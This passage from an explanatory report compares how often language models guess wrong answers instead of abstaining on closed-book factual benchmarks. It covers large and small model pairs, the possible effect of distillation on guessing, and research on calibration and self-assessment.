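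A model's developer predicts its guessing rate better than how much the model knows does. The 30 configurations include twelve from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic, with almost the same average accuracy, 40% and 41%. OpenAI's models guessed on 75% of the questions they did not answer correctly, and Anthropic's guessed on 61%. Google's seven models were the most accurate, at 48%, and guessed the most, at 82%.

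The gap is clearest in pairs of models with similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort and GPT-5 at high effort answered 40% and 41% of the questions correctly. Of the questions it didn't get right, Sonnet gave wrong answers to 46%, or 28% of all the questions. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 82% of the questions it didn't get right, or 49% of all the questions. A user comparing only their accuracy would miss that GPT-5 gave over 20 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

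Nor did the leaders become more careful as they improved during the following months. Here is the most accurate model at three dates, all on the original version of the test:

- In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the lead at 39%, with guessing rates of 64% and 81%.
- By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 56% and a guessing rate of 91%.
- By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67% and a guessing rate of 73%.

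Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4, but it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, much the same as Grok 4's 39%, because it was more likely to guess when it didn't have the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than either, at about 24%, because it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the same cancellation between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, the model it replaced. Fable 5.1 knew slightly more but also guessed more, so their net scores were level. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers together cover about 91% of them, so the other two or three points must be partly correct answers.

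The Fable models' scores include some answers from an older model, because Anthropic's safety filters pass some queries to it. When Fable 5 launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in its place. Artificial Analysis attributed Fable 5's lead at that time mainly to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. It also suggested that this accuracy might mean Fable 5 was larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, since accuracy closely follows size among open-weight models.

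### The current leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed the easiest questions and kept 3,000, half the original number. Some of the questions are public, so developers could train on them. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had been training on the published answers, we would expect the public scores to be higher.

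At the start of November 2026, different models led on accuracy, net score and guessing rate. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, against 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Cohere's Command A+ (14%) had the lowest guessing rates. The figures don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later that month, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

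These lists overlap only partly, but any two of the three figures determine the third. Let *A* be accuracy, *H* the guessing rate and *S* the net score, all as fractions. Wrong answers are *H*(1 − *A*), so the net score is:

*S* = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*)

Rearranging gives:

*A* = (*S* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share answered correctly is (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answered 22% wrongly. Its guessing rate is therefore 22 / 32, or 69%.

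Gemini 4 Argon is not in the top three by net score, so it can't have scored more than Fable 5.1's 46. Its guessing rate is 4%, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. Its accuracy in the table is an assumed value close to that maximum. The accuracy of about 10% for Command A+ is also assumed.

| Model, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Guessing rate on missed questions | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering |
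|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Command A+ | 10% | 14% | 13% | 56% |

All these figures come from rounded scores and could be off by a point or so.

Among the first three models, the more accurate a model is, the more wrong answers it gives. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate and gives the most false answers, on every measure in the table. Gemini 4 Argon is probably 20 points less accurate and gives about a tenth as many false answers.

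Command A+ is wrong on more than half the questions it attempts, even though it guesses on only 14% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. That low guessing rate makes it look far more reliable than Fable 5.1, but it knows so few of the answers that its wrong guesses still outnumber its correct answers. On questions this hard, Fable 5.1 is wrong on about a quarter of the questions it attempts, although Command A+ offers an answer much less often.

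Fable 5.1 fits the March pattern. A model with 68% accuracy that guessed on 75% of the questions it didn't get right would be wrong on 26% of its attempts, and Fable 5.1 is wrong on 24%. The same assumption predicts an error rate of 35% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but its actual rate is 7%. Gemini 4 Argon departs even further from the pattern. If its accuracy is close to 48%, the predicted error rate is about 45% and the actual one about 4%. Both Gemini models show that a frontier model can know a great deal and still abstain on most of the questions it can't answer.

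When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, 35 of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions. Based on the figures above, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a right or wrong answer to about 63%, and Argon to about 50%.

#### Which model is best depends on the cost of a mistake

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *p* points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*p* and Carbon about 59 − 5*p*, which are equal when *p* is a little over 0.5. So Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at most roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good.

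That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions who will check each answer anyway. With a penalty of about 4, Argon would overtake Carbon too, if its accuracy is close to 48%. With Wei and colleagues' example penalty of 9, Fable 5.1 would score about −130, Carbon about +17 and Argon about +29.

Users therefore can't tell from accuracy which of these models will mislead them least. The guessing rate alone isn't enough either, because a model can keep it low by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest guessing rate Jackson and colleagues listed in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on that list, 44. Fable 5.1 was more accurate but had a net score of 43, so GPT-6 Astra must have given fewer wrong answers.

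### Other benchmarks

Results on other closed-book tests can look more favourable, partly because the tests use different rates. On KGHaluBench, the benchmark built from a knowledge graph, larger proprietary models hallucinated less than smaller ones. Its rate is the share of all responses that contain a hallucination, which is close to this report's overall error rate. The overall error rate also falls as accuracy rises on AA-Omniscience, from 75% in the least accurate group of configurations to 40% in the most accurate.

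So the two benchmarks do not contradict each other. KGHaluBench's result would hold even if its large models were no more willing to abstain than its small ones, because a model that knows more faces fewer questions it can't answer. To find out whether the large models were more willing to abstain, we would have to divide each model's hallucinations by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, as the earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma did.

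SimpleQA Verified has a different limitation. Yona and colleagues found that most leading models decline very few of its questions, so their guessing rates would all be close to 100%. We can therefore use the test to rank models by how much they know, but not to judge whether the top models are better at recognising what they don't know.

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard, reports accuracy on attempted questions as well as plain accuracy, but both rise with knowledge even if a model's readiness to guess never changes. On AA-Omniscience, accuracy on attempted questions would rank Fable 5.1 far above Command A+, and Gemini 4 Carbon above both. That ranking would reflect the quality of the answers each model gives, but it would hide that Fable 5.1 answers about two thirds of the questions it should have declined to answer.

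## Do small and distilled models keep answering when they know less?

The small, cheap models that developers usually sell alongside their most capable ones answer fewer factual questions correctly. They are also wrong more often when they do answer. But in most of the pairs compared below, the smaller model declines a larger share of the questions it can't get right. Only one small model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, clearly guesses more than the larger model it is paired with.

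Many small models learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. According to a popular theory, a student model trained on answers it could not have produced itself might learn to answer whether or not it knows. Experiments support part of this theory, but developers seem able to reverse the effect with further training.

### Which models are the small ones?

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, so outsiders judge size from names, prices and the developer's own descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "our most intelligent model" and prices it at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2, and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends for fast everyday work at scale, costs $0.10. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, also ranks GPT-6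 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Astra in both price and power.

OpenAI was more explicit about the sizes of the previous generation, GPT-5.6. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it said the family came in "three model sizes", with Sol the most expensive, Terra in the middle and Luna the cheapest. Luna was therefore the smallest GPT-5.6 model, and GPT-6 Luna is almost certainly the smallest GPT-6 model.

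Price is only a rough guide to how much smaller Luna is than Astra. Luna's input price was $1 when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. It later fell to a promotional $0.20, then to $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, even though the newer model scores better. OpenAI attributes the latest cut to cheaper ways of running the models. Astra may therefore be much less than a hundred times the size of Luna.

### Small models and their larger siblings

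Each cell in the table gives the larger model's figure first. The pairs come from three closed-book tests: SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and PersonQA (OpenAI's own set of questions about people). Scores on different tests aren't comparable, so only the difference within each row is informative.

| Larger / smaller model | Test | Accuracy | Guessing rate on missed questions | Error rate when answering |
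|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus / Claude 3 Haiku | SimpleQA | 24% / 5% | 48% / 21% | 61% / 79% |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | SimpleQA | 38% / 9% | 98% / 99% | 61% / 91% |
| o1-preview / o1-mini | SimpleQA | 43% / 8% | 84% / 69% | 53% / 89% |
| o3 / o4-mini | PersonQA | 59% / 36% | 80% / 75% | 36% / 57% |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 mini (thinking) | SimpleQA | 55% / 22% | 89% / 33% | 42% / 54% |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 nano (thinking) | SimpleQA | 55% / 11% | 89% / 35% | 42% / 74% |
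| Claude 4.1 Opus / Claude 4.5 Haiku | AA-Omniscience | 36% / 16% | 48% / 26% | 46% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 / Claude Haiku 5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 65% / 35% | 50% / 34% | 21% / 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra / GPT-6 Luna | AA-Omniscience | 63% / lower | 50% / 79% | 23% / above 32% |

Wei and colleagues published the counts behind the first three rows in 2024, and the GPT-5 rows come from OpenAI's system card. The accuracy figures in the last two rows are estimates calculated from other scores. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 on the current list from Artificial Analysis. Combined with a guessing rate of about 50%, that implies an accuracy of about 65%. The estimate for Astra assumes that its guessing rate of about 50% goes with the net score of 44 that Jackson and colleagues listed in September 2026.

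In all nine rows, the smaller model is less accurate and is wrong more often when it answers. It has a lower guessing rate in seven of them, although the five-point gap between o3 and o4-mini is too small to mean much. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both guessed almost every time.

Google's models fit the same pattern. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite guesses on about 27% of the questions it misses, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash guesses on about 61%.

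These pairs are not a random sample, and six of the nine rows are OpenAI's. They also look different from the 254 configurations in the March 2026 results, where the least accurate models guessed slightly more than the most accurate ones. Many of those were small open models such as the Qwen3.5 series, the smallest of which guessed on about 80% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic, and more recently OpenAI and Google, gave some of their small commercial models extra training in when to decline, and the developers of many open models did not.

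### Small models that keep guessing

OpenAI's o4-mini is a well-known example of a small model that hallucinates often. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate for o4-mini on PersonQA, compared with 59% and 33% for the larger o3. OpenAI said it expected this result because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more".

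The numbers support this explanation if "hallucinate more" means giving more wrong answers, but they don't show that o4-mini was more willing to guess. OpenAI's hallucination rates appear to be shares of all questions, as they are in its GPT-5 card. On that reading, o4-mini did not answer 64% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to three quarters of those, while o3 did not answer 41% correctly and gave wrong answers to four fifths of those. If o4-mini had guessed as readily as o3, 59% of its answers would have been wrong, compared with the actual 57%. Almost the whole gap between the two models therefore comes from how much they know.

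The card doesn't define the hallucination rate precisely, and it could also mean the share of attempted questions answered wrongly. The guessing rates would then be about 71% for o3 and 52% for o4-mini. The rate for o4-mini is lower under both readings, but the gap is wider under this one.

The card also compares o3 with o1, an older reasoning model that was not sold as a small variant. On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, so it guessed on about 30% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It knew less than o3 and gave half as many false answers. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and says it does not yet understand why. The guessing rate rose by about 50 points from o1 to o3, ten times the difference between o3 and its smaller counterpart.

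Small models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheap models in 2024. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly, and declined less than 1%. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and declined about three quarters.

GPT-4o mini's extra 3.5 points of accuracy may not mean that it knew more. Haiku would have caught up if it had answered the questions it declined and got one in 21 of them right, which luck and half-remembered facts could plausibly produce. So the two models may have known about the same amount, even though GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many false answers as Haiku.

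GPT-6 Luna is the strongest current example of a small model that guesses more than its larger counterpart, Astra. On AA-Omniscience, Luna guesses on roughly 79% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, compared with about 50% for Astra. If Luna knew as much as Astra, its extra guessing alone would make it wrong on 32% of its attempts, compared with Astra's 23%. Luna almost certainly knows less, so the true figure must be higher. If it answered 30% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on about 65% of its attempts.

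OpenAI's own factuality results for Luna look much better. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), Luna at higher effort settings matches GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of the previous generation, on OpenAI's test of user-flagged conversations. That test doesn't separate out the questions a model can't answer, where Luna and Astra differ most.

How much Luna's guessing matters depends on the job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* suggests using another of the company's cheaper models to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software. A small model doing that job rarely has to rely on memory, because the facts are in the document. A customer who asks the same model about a tax rule without attaching a document is much more exposed to its guesses.

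### Small models that decline more often

Claude 4.5 Haiku was the first small model to stand out for caution on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025 it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it guessed on 26% of those it didn't answer correctly. The lowest guessing rate among Anthropic's larger models at the time was 48%. Jackson and colleagues grouped Haiku with Llama 3.1 405B as models with lower knowledge and higher reliability. They judged it more reliable than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open model with similar accuracy that guessed much more. Only one model in that first comparison attempted fewer than 65% of the questions. It attempted 42%, and it was almost certainly Haiku.

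Jackson and colleagues suggest that small, cautious models suit work with tools, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up. This is a good argument, but a model also needs some knowledge to search well. In the launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). A model that had never heard of it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find irrelevant pages.

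OpenAI's small models also began to guess less between 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o mini almost always guessed instead of declining to answer, and so did o4-mini on SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini guessed on 33% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and the even smaller GPT-5 nano on 35%, while the full GPT-5 guessed on 89%. GPT-5 nano gave 31 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-5 gave 40, although GPT-5 answered five times as many questions correctly.

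Mini and nano guess at nearly the same rate when they don't know the answer, but nano knows half as much. As a result, 74% of the answers nano gives are wrong, compared with 54% for mini.

The most extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, with a guessing rate of 1%. Judging by its name, it has about one billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. The closest models in the September 2026 list from Jackson and colleagues were G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, at 12% and 13%, which also seem to be small judging by their names.

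MiniCPM5-1B shows that a model can abstain without knowing much. Such a model may easily recognise that it can't answer a specialist question, because it can answer almost none of them.

### Why a cautious small model can still be less reliable

A model that knows less has to guess much less to keep the same ratio of wrong answers to right ones. That ratio is *H*(1 − *A*) / *A*, where *A* is the model's accuracy and *H* is its guessing rate.

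Claude Haiku 5.5 guesses less than Claude Opus 5.5, but about 39% of the answers it attempts are wrong, compared with about 21% for Opus. Haiku's error rate is higher because it answers only 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for Opus.

For its answers to be correct as often as Opus's, Haiku would have to cut its guessing rate from 34% to about 14%, or keep guessing at the same rate and raise its accuracy from 35% to about 56%. A year earlier, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guessing rate of 26% and would have needed 16% to match Claude 4.1 Opus.

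Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite guesses at less than half the rate of Flash. By the same formula, if Flash answers 50% of the questions correctly, Flash-Lite needs an accuracy of about 31% for its answers to be as reliable as Flash's. A small model could reach that, so Flash-Lite may be an exception to the pattern in the table.

A cautious small model can still give fewer wrong answers over a whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and Claude 4.1 Opus about 31, because Haiku answered fewer questions. A larger share of the answers Haiku did give were wrong. In the current pair, the smaller model gives more wrong answers over the whole test, with about 22 per hundred questions for Haiku 5.5 and about 17 for Opus 5.5.

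### Training a model on answers it doesn't know

In a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good replies, can teach models to guess. Suppose a training example asks who designed a particular bridge and gives the engineer's name. If the model already knows the fact, it learns to retrieve it. Otherwise, it can learn only the fact itself or a general habit of naming an engineer when asked about a bridge. After thousands of such examples, the habit may spread to every question of the same kind.

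Distillation should make this worse, because the teacher knows more than the student. Suppose the teacher is given 100 training questions, answers the 60 it knows and declines the other 40. If the student knows only 20 of those 60 answers, its training data contain confident answers to 40 questions it can't answer and refusals for 40 more. The student therefore learns to answer half the questions it doesn't know, even though the teacher never guessed.

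We can write this as a formula. Let *k*ₜ and *k*ₛ be the shares of questions that the teacher and the student know, and let *g*ₜ be the teacher's own guessing rate. The teacher declines a share (1 − *k*ₜ)(1 − *g*ₜ) of all the questions. If the student already knows nothing that the teacher doesn't, and copies the teacher's habits exactly, its guessing rate will be:

*g*ₛ = 1 − (1 − *k*ₜ)(1 − *g*ₜ) / (1 − *k*ₛ)

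Because the student knows less than the teacher, this is always at least as high as *g*ₜ. If a distilled model simply copies its teacher, it should therefore guess more than the teacher does, and the difference should grow with the gap in knowledge.

If Claude Haiku 5.5 had learned this way from Opus 5.5, it would guess on about 73% of the questions it misses, but it guesses on 34%. GPT-5 mini would guess on about 94%, but it guesses on 33%. GPT-6 Luna is much closer to the prediction. If its accuracy is around 30%, the formula gives 73%, and its actual rate is about 79%. That is suggestive, but many other things could produce a rate of 79%, including OpenAI choosing to favor helpfulness over caution in its cheapest model.

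The formula assumes that when the student doesn't know an answer, it can't tell whether the teacher does. In practice it may have some clues, since a teacher probably declines the most obscure questions. If the student learned to decline those and answer the rest, it would guess mostly on moderately difficult questions whose answers only the teacher knew.

#### The 2024 experiment

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of unknown facts directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-M and short questions made from a database of facts about people, places and works.

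They first tested what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, recording both the model's top answer and a batch of randomly sampled answers. A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was always right and "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. Two categories in between covered facts that the model sometimes got right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized training sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

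The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering other questions. When trained to the end on only unknown facts, it answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43.2% when trained on facts it sometimes got right. Stopping the training early prevented most of the damage, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. It scored 37.5% with the unknown facts and 43.6% with the facts it sometimes got right.

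Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a line to the results of all the runs. They estimated that learning a training set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 points, while learning one of only known facts would raise it by about 7. The effect was smaller, about 3 points, on kinds of question missing from the training data.

These results show that learning new facts through fine-tuning can make a model worse at using the facts it already has. They are weaker evidence about guessing, because every fine-tuned model in these runs answered every question and so couldn't become more willing to guess.

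A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to this question. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on the original answers attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled set attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 43 and 57 for the first model. Relabelling reduced the guessing rate from 100% to about 35%, but the model also gave about seven fewer right answers per hundred questions.

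So the same unknown questions taught the model either to guess or to abstain, depending on the answers paired with them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When they asked a fine-tuned model about something unfamiliar, its reply tended towards the replies in the unfamiliar training examples. The model produced a plausible guess if those examples had ordinary answers, and refused if they had refusals.

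Both studies used ordinary fine-tuning data, and neither distilled a model from a teacher. Their findings plausibly extend to distillation, because a teacher's answers may also contain facts the student doesn't know.

### What distilled models do

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT gave informal evidence of the problem. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. More targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but little of its factual knowledge, so a reader who judged them by style would have trusted them too much.

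How a model is distilled may affect how often it hallucinates. A student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives similar probabilities to 1974 and 1975 as an album's release year, the finished text contains only one of those years, so a student trained on it doesn't see the uncertainty. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025), models that learned from a teacher's probabilities hallucinated less than models given standard fine-tuning.

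However, their tests involved summarising documents, which is weak evidence about answers from memory. Probabilities also help only where the teacher has doubts. When a teacher is 99% sure of a fact its student has never seen, the teacher's probabilities are almost the same as a plain answer, so the student has the same problem as before.

Google has disclosed that it used distillation from a larger model to train the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and again in the later stages of training Gemma 3. Both families guess often. Gemma 3 4B had the highest guessing rate in the March 2026 results, and in KGHaluBench, Gemma 2 9B was about twice as likely to guess as the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

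The theory predicts this pattern, but Google's large models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, also guessed heavily in this period, so the Gemma results may just reflect how Google trained its models in general. Meta also trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they consistently got wrong, which could explain the difference between Gemma and Llama even if distillation had no effect.

Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, is a counterexample. Abdin and colleagues (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024) trained it largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o, which they call its teacher. GPT-4o almost never declined a SimpleQA question, but the finished phi-4 declined most of them because Abdin and colleagues had added training examples in which the right reply was to admit ignorance. This lowered phi-4's score on the standard SimpleQA measure, though they argue that its behaviour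 improved. A student can therefore be much more cautious than its teacher if the developer trains it to be.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell whether either case applies. Google said in 2024 that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but such statements are uncommon. The launch report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna says only that OpenAI trained them with methods similar to Astra's. Those methods could include learning from Astra's answers, or OpenAI could have run the same process on a smaller model. Even developers that confirm distillation rarely say whether the student learned facts from the teacher or only skills such as coding, or whether they removed answers the student could not have known.

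Comparing a small model with its larger sibling can't show whether training on a teacher's factual answers affects how often the small model guesses, because the two models differ in several other ways. A proper test would train two copies of the same small model, one with those answers and one without, and compare how often each guessed on questions that neither answered correctly.

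## Do larger models better recognise what they do not know?

Larger models are usually better calibrated than smaller ones, meaning that their confidence in an answer is closer to the chance that it is right. Part of this improvement comes from giving more right answers. Studies of how well a model can pick out its own wrong answers find that size helps in some model families and not in others. Studies that count how often models decline questions they can't answer mostly find no benefit from size.

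A guessing rate can't settle the question, because it reflects a model's answering threshold as well as its ability to spot its own errors.

### Confidence and the answering threshold

Suppose we make a model answer five questions and record its confidence in each answer:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

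The standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them except question 4 against question 3. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

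Suppose the model can abstain and answers only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 20%, it answers every question, so its guessing rate on missed questions is 100%. At 50%, it gives two right answers and one wrong one and declines the other two questions, so it guesses on one of the three questions it misses, a rate of 33%. At 70%, it gives two right answers and no wrong ones, so the rate is 0%. The model's confidence in each answer is the same in all three cases.

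Calibration is separate from the ordering that AUROC measures. The five confidence levels average 60%, and three of the five answers are right, so on average this model is well calibrated. If we halved every confidence level, the average would fall to 30% and the model would be badly underconfident, but the AUROC would still be 0.83 because the order would not change. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps. A lower error is better.

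Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it answers only the 50 it is most confident about. With an AUROC of 0.5, it would get half of those right. With 0.7, it would get about 64% right, and with 0.9 about 82%, assuming that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured a model's confidence separately from its threshold for answering. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options, and took the model's confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When they added a fifth option for abstaining and advised the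 model to be careful, GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77%.

By these figures, GPT-4o's guessing rate is 19%, compared with 98% on the original SimpleQA questions in the 2024 tests by Wei and colleagues. The two tests differ in format as well as instructions, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model's guessing rate under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how well it could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

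GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. If the 57% of questions it declined had been those on which it was least confident, about 94% of its remaining answers should have been right, given its AUROC of 0.90 and the same bell-curve assumption. In fact 69% were right. Adding the fifth option also changed which of the four answers the model favoured on 18% of questions, which may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, a model's abstentions can evidently be a much cruder signal of what it does not know than its confidence is.

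Kumaran and colleagues also changed a model's confidence directly. They found a pattern of internal activity in Google's Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence one. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

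### Evidence that self-assessment improves with size

The best-known evidence that larger models better recognise what they do not know comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The models shared the same design and training set-up, which makes the comparison more reliable than most, because differences in training can't be mistaken for effects of size.

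On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with model size in almost every case. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

They then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" served as its confidence. Without worked examples, these probabilities clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration was good, and in almost all cases self-assessment improved with model size.

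Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's accuracy can affect how good it seems at checking its answers. Kadavath and colleagues compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it approved, meaning those it rated more likely true than false. The gap grew with model size, which they took as a sign that larger models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the gap can grow even if checking doesn't improve. Suppose that two models each approve 72% of their right answers and 28% of their wrong ones. If the first is right 10% of the time, 22% of the answers it approves will be right, a gain of 12 points. If the second is right 50% of the time, 72% of the answers it approves will be right, a gain of 22 points.

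Another experiment avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks outside this training, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for supplying the missing last word of a passage. These scores generally rose with model size. Since AUROC doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, this is better evidence that larger models are better at recognising what they do not know.

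The models may have learned to recognise difficult questions in general rather than the gaps in their own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's predicted chance of success averaged 46% on trivia questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only model B got right. B's predictions averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only A got right. So each model had some ability to recognise what it knew in particular, but the difference was only about six points.

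Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied pretrained models, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The assistant versions they tried looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities largely fixed this. Users of commercial products only see models after further training.

Later studies broadly confirm the trend in calibration. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that higher-capacity models were better calibrated and better at predicting their own failures. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which tested models on factual relations, found that calibration error fell with size in most model families. However, the Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models, so newer models aren't always better.

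*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that earlier research has repeatedly found better calibration in larger models. Its own tests measure how well measures of confidence work when the wording of a prompt or answer changes. Larger models did slightly better on these tests, but the trend was often inconsistent across models and methods.

### Better calibration without better sorting

A model can become better calibrated without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models of several sizes to state their confidence as a number. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on every test. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant level of confidence, not because they expressed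 more doubt.

For example, suppose a small model and a large one both report 90% confidence in every answer. If the small model is right 40% of the time and the large one 80%, their calibration errors are 50 and 10 points. Yet both have an AUROC of 0.5, because their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

This mechanism applies to confidence that a model states in words or numbers. It can't fully explain the results of Kadavath and colleagues, who measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities and found that AUROC also improved. But it makes a falling calibration error weak evidence that models are getting better at recognising what they do and don't know, particularly if their stated confidence stays high.

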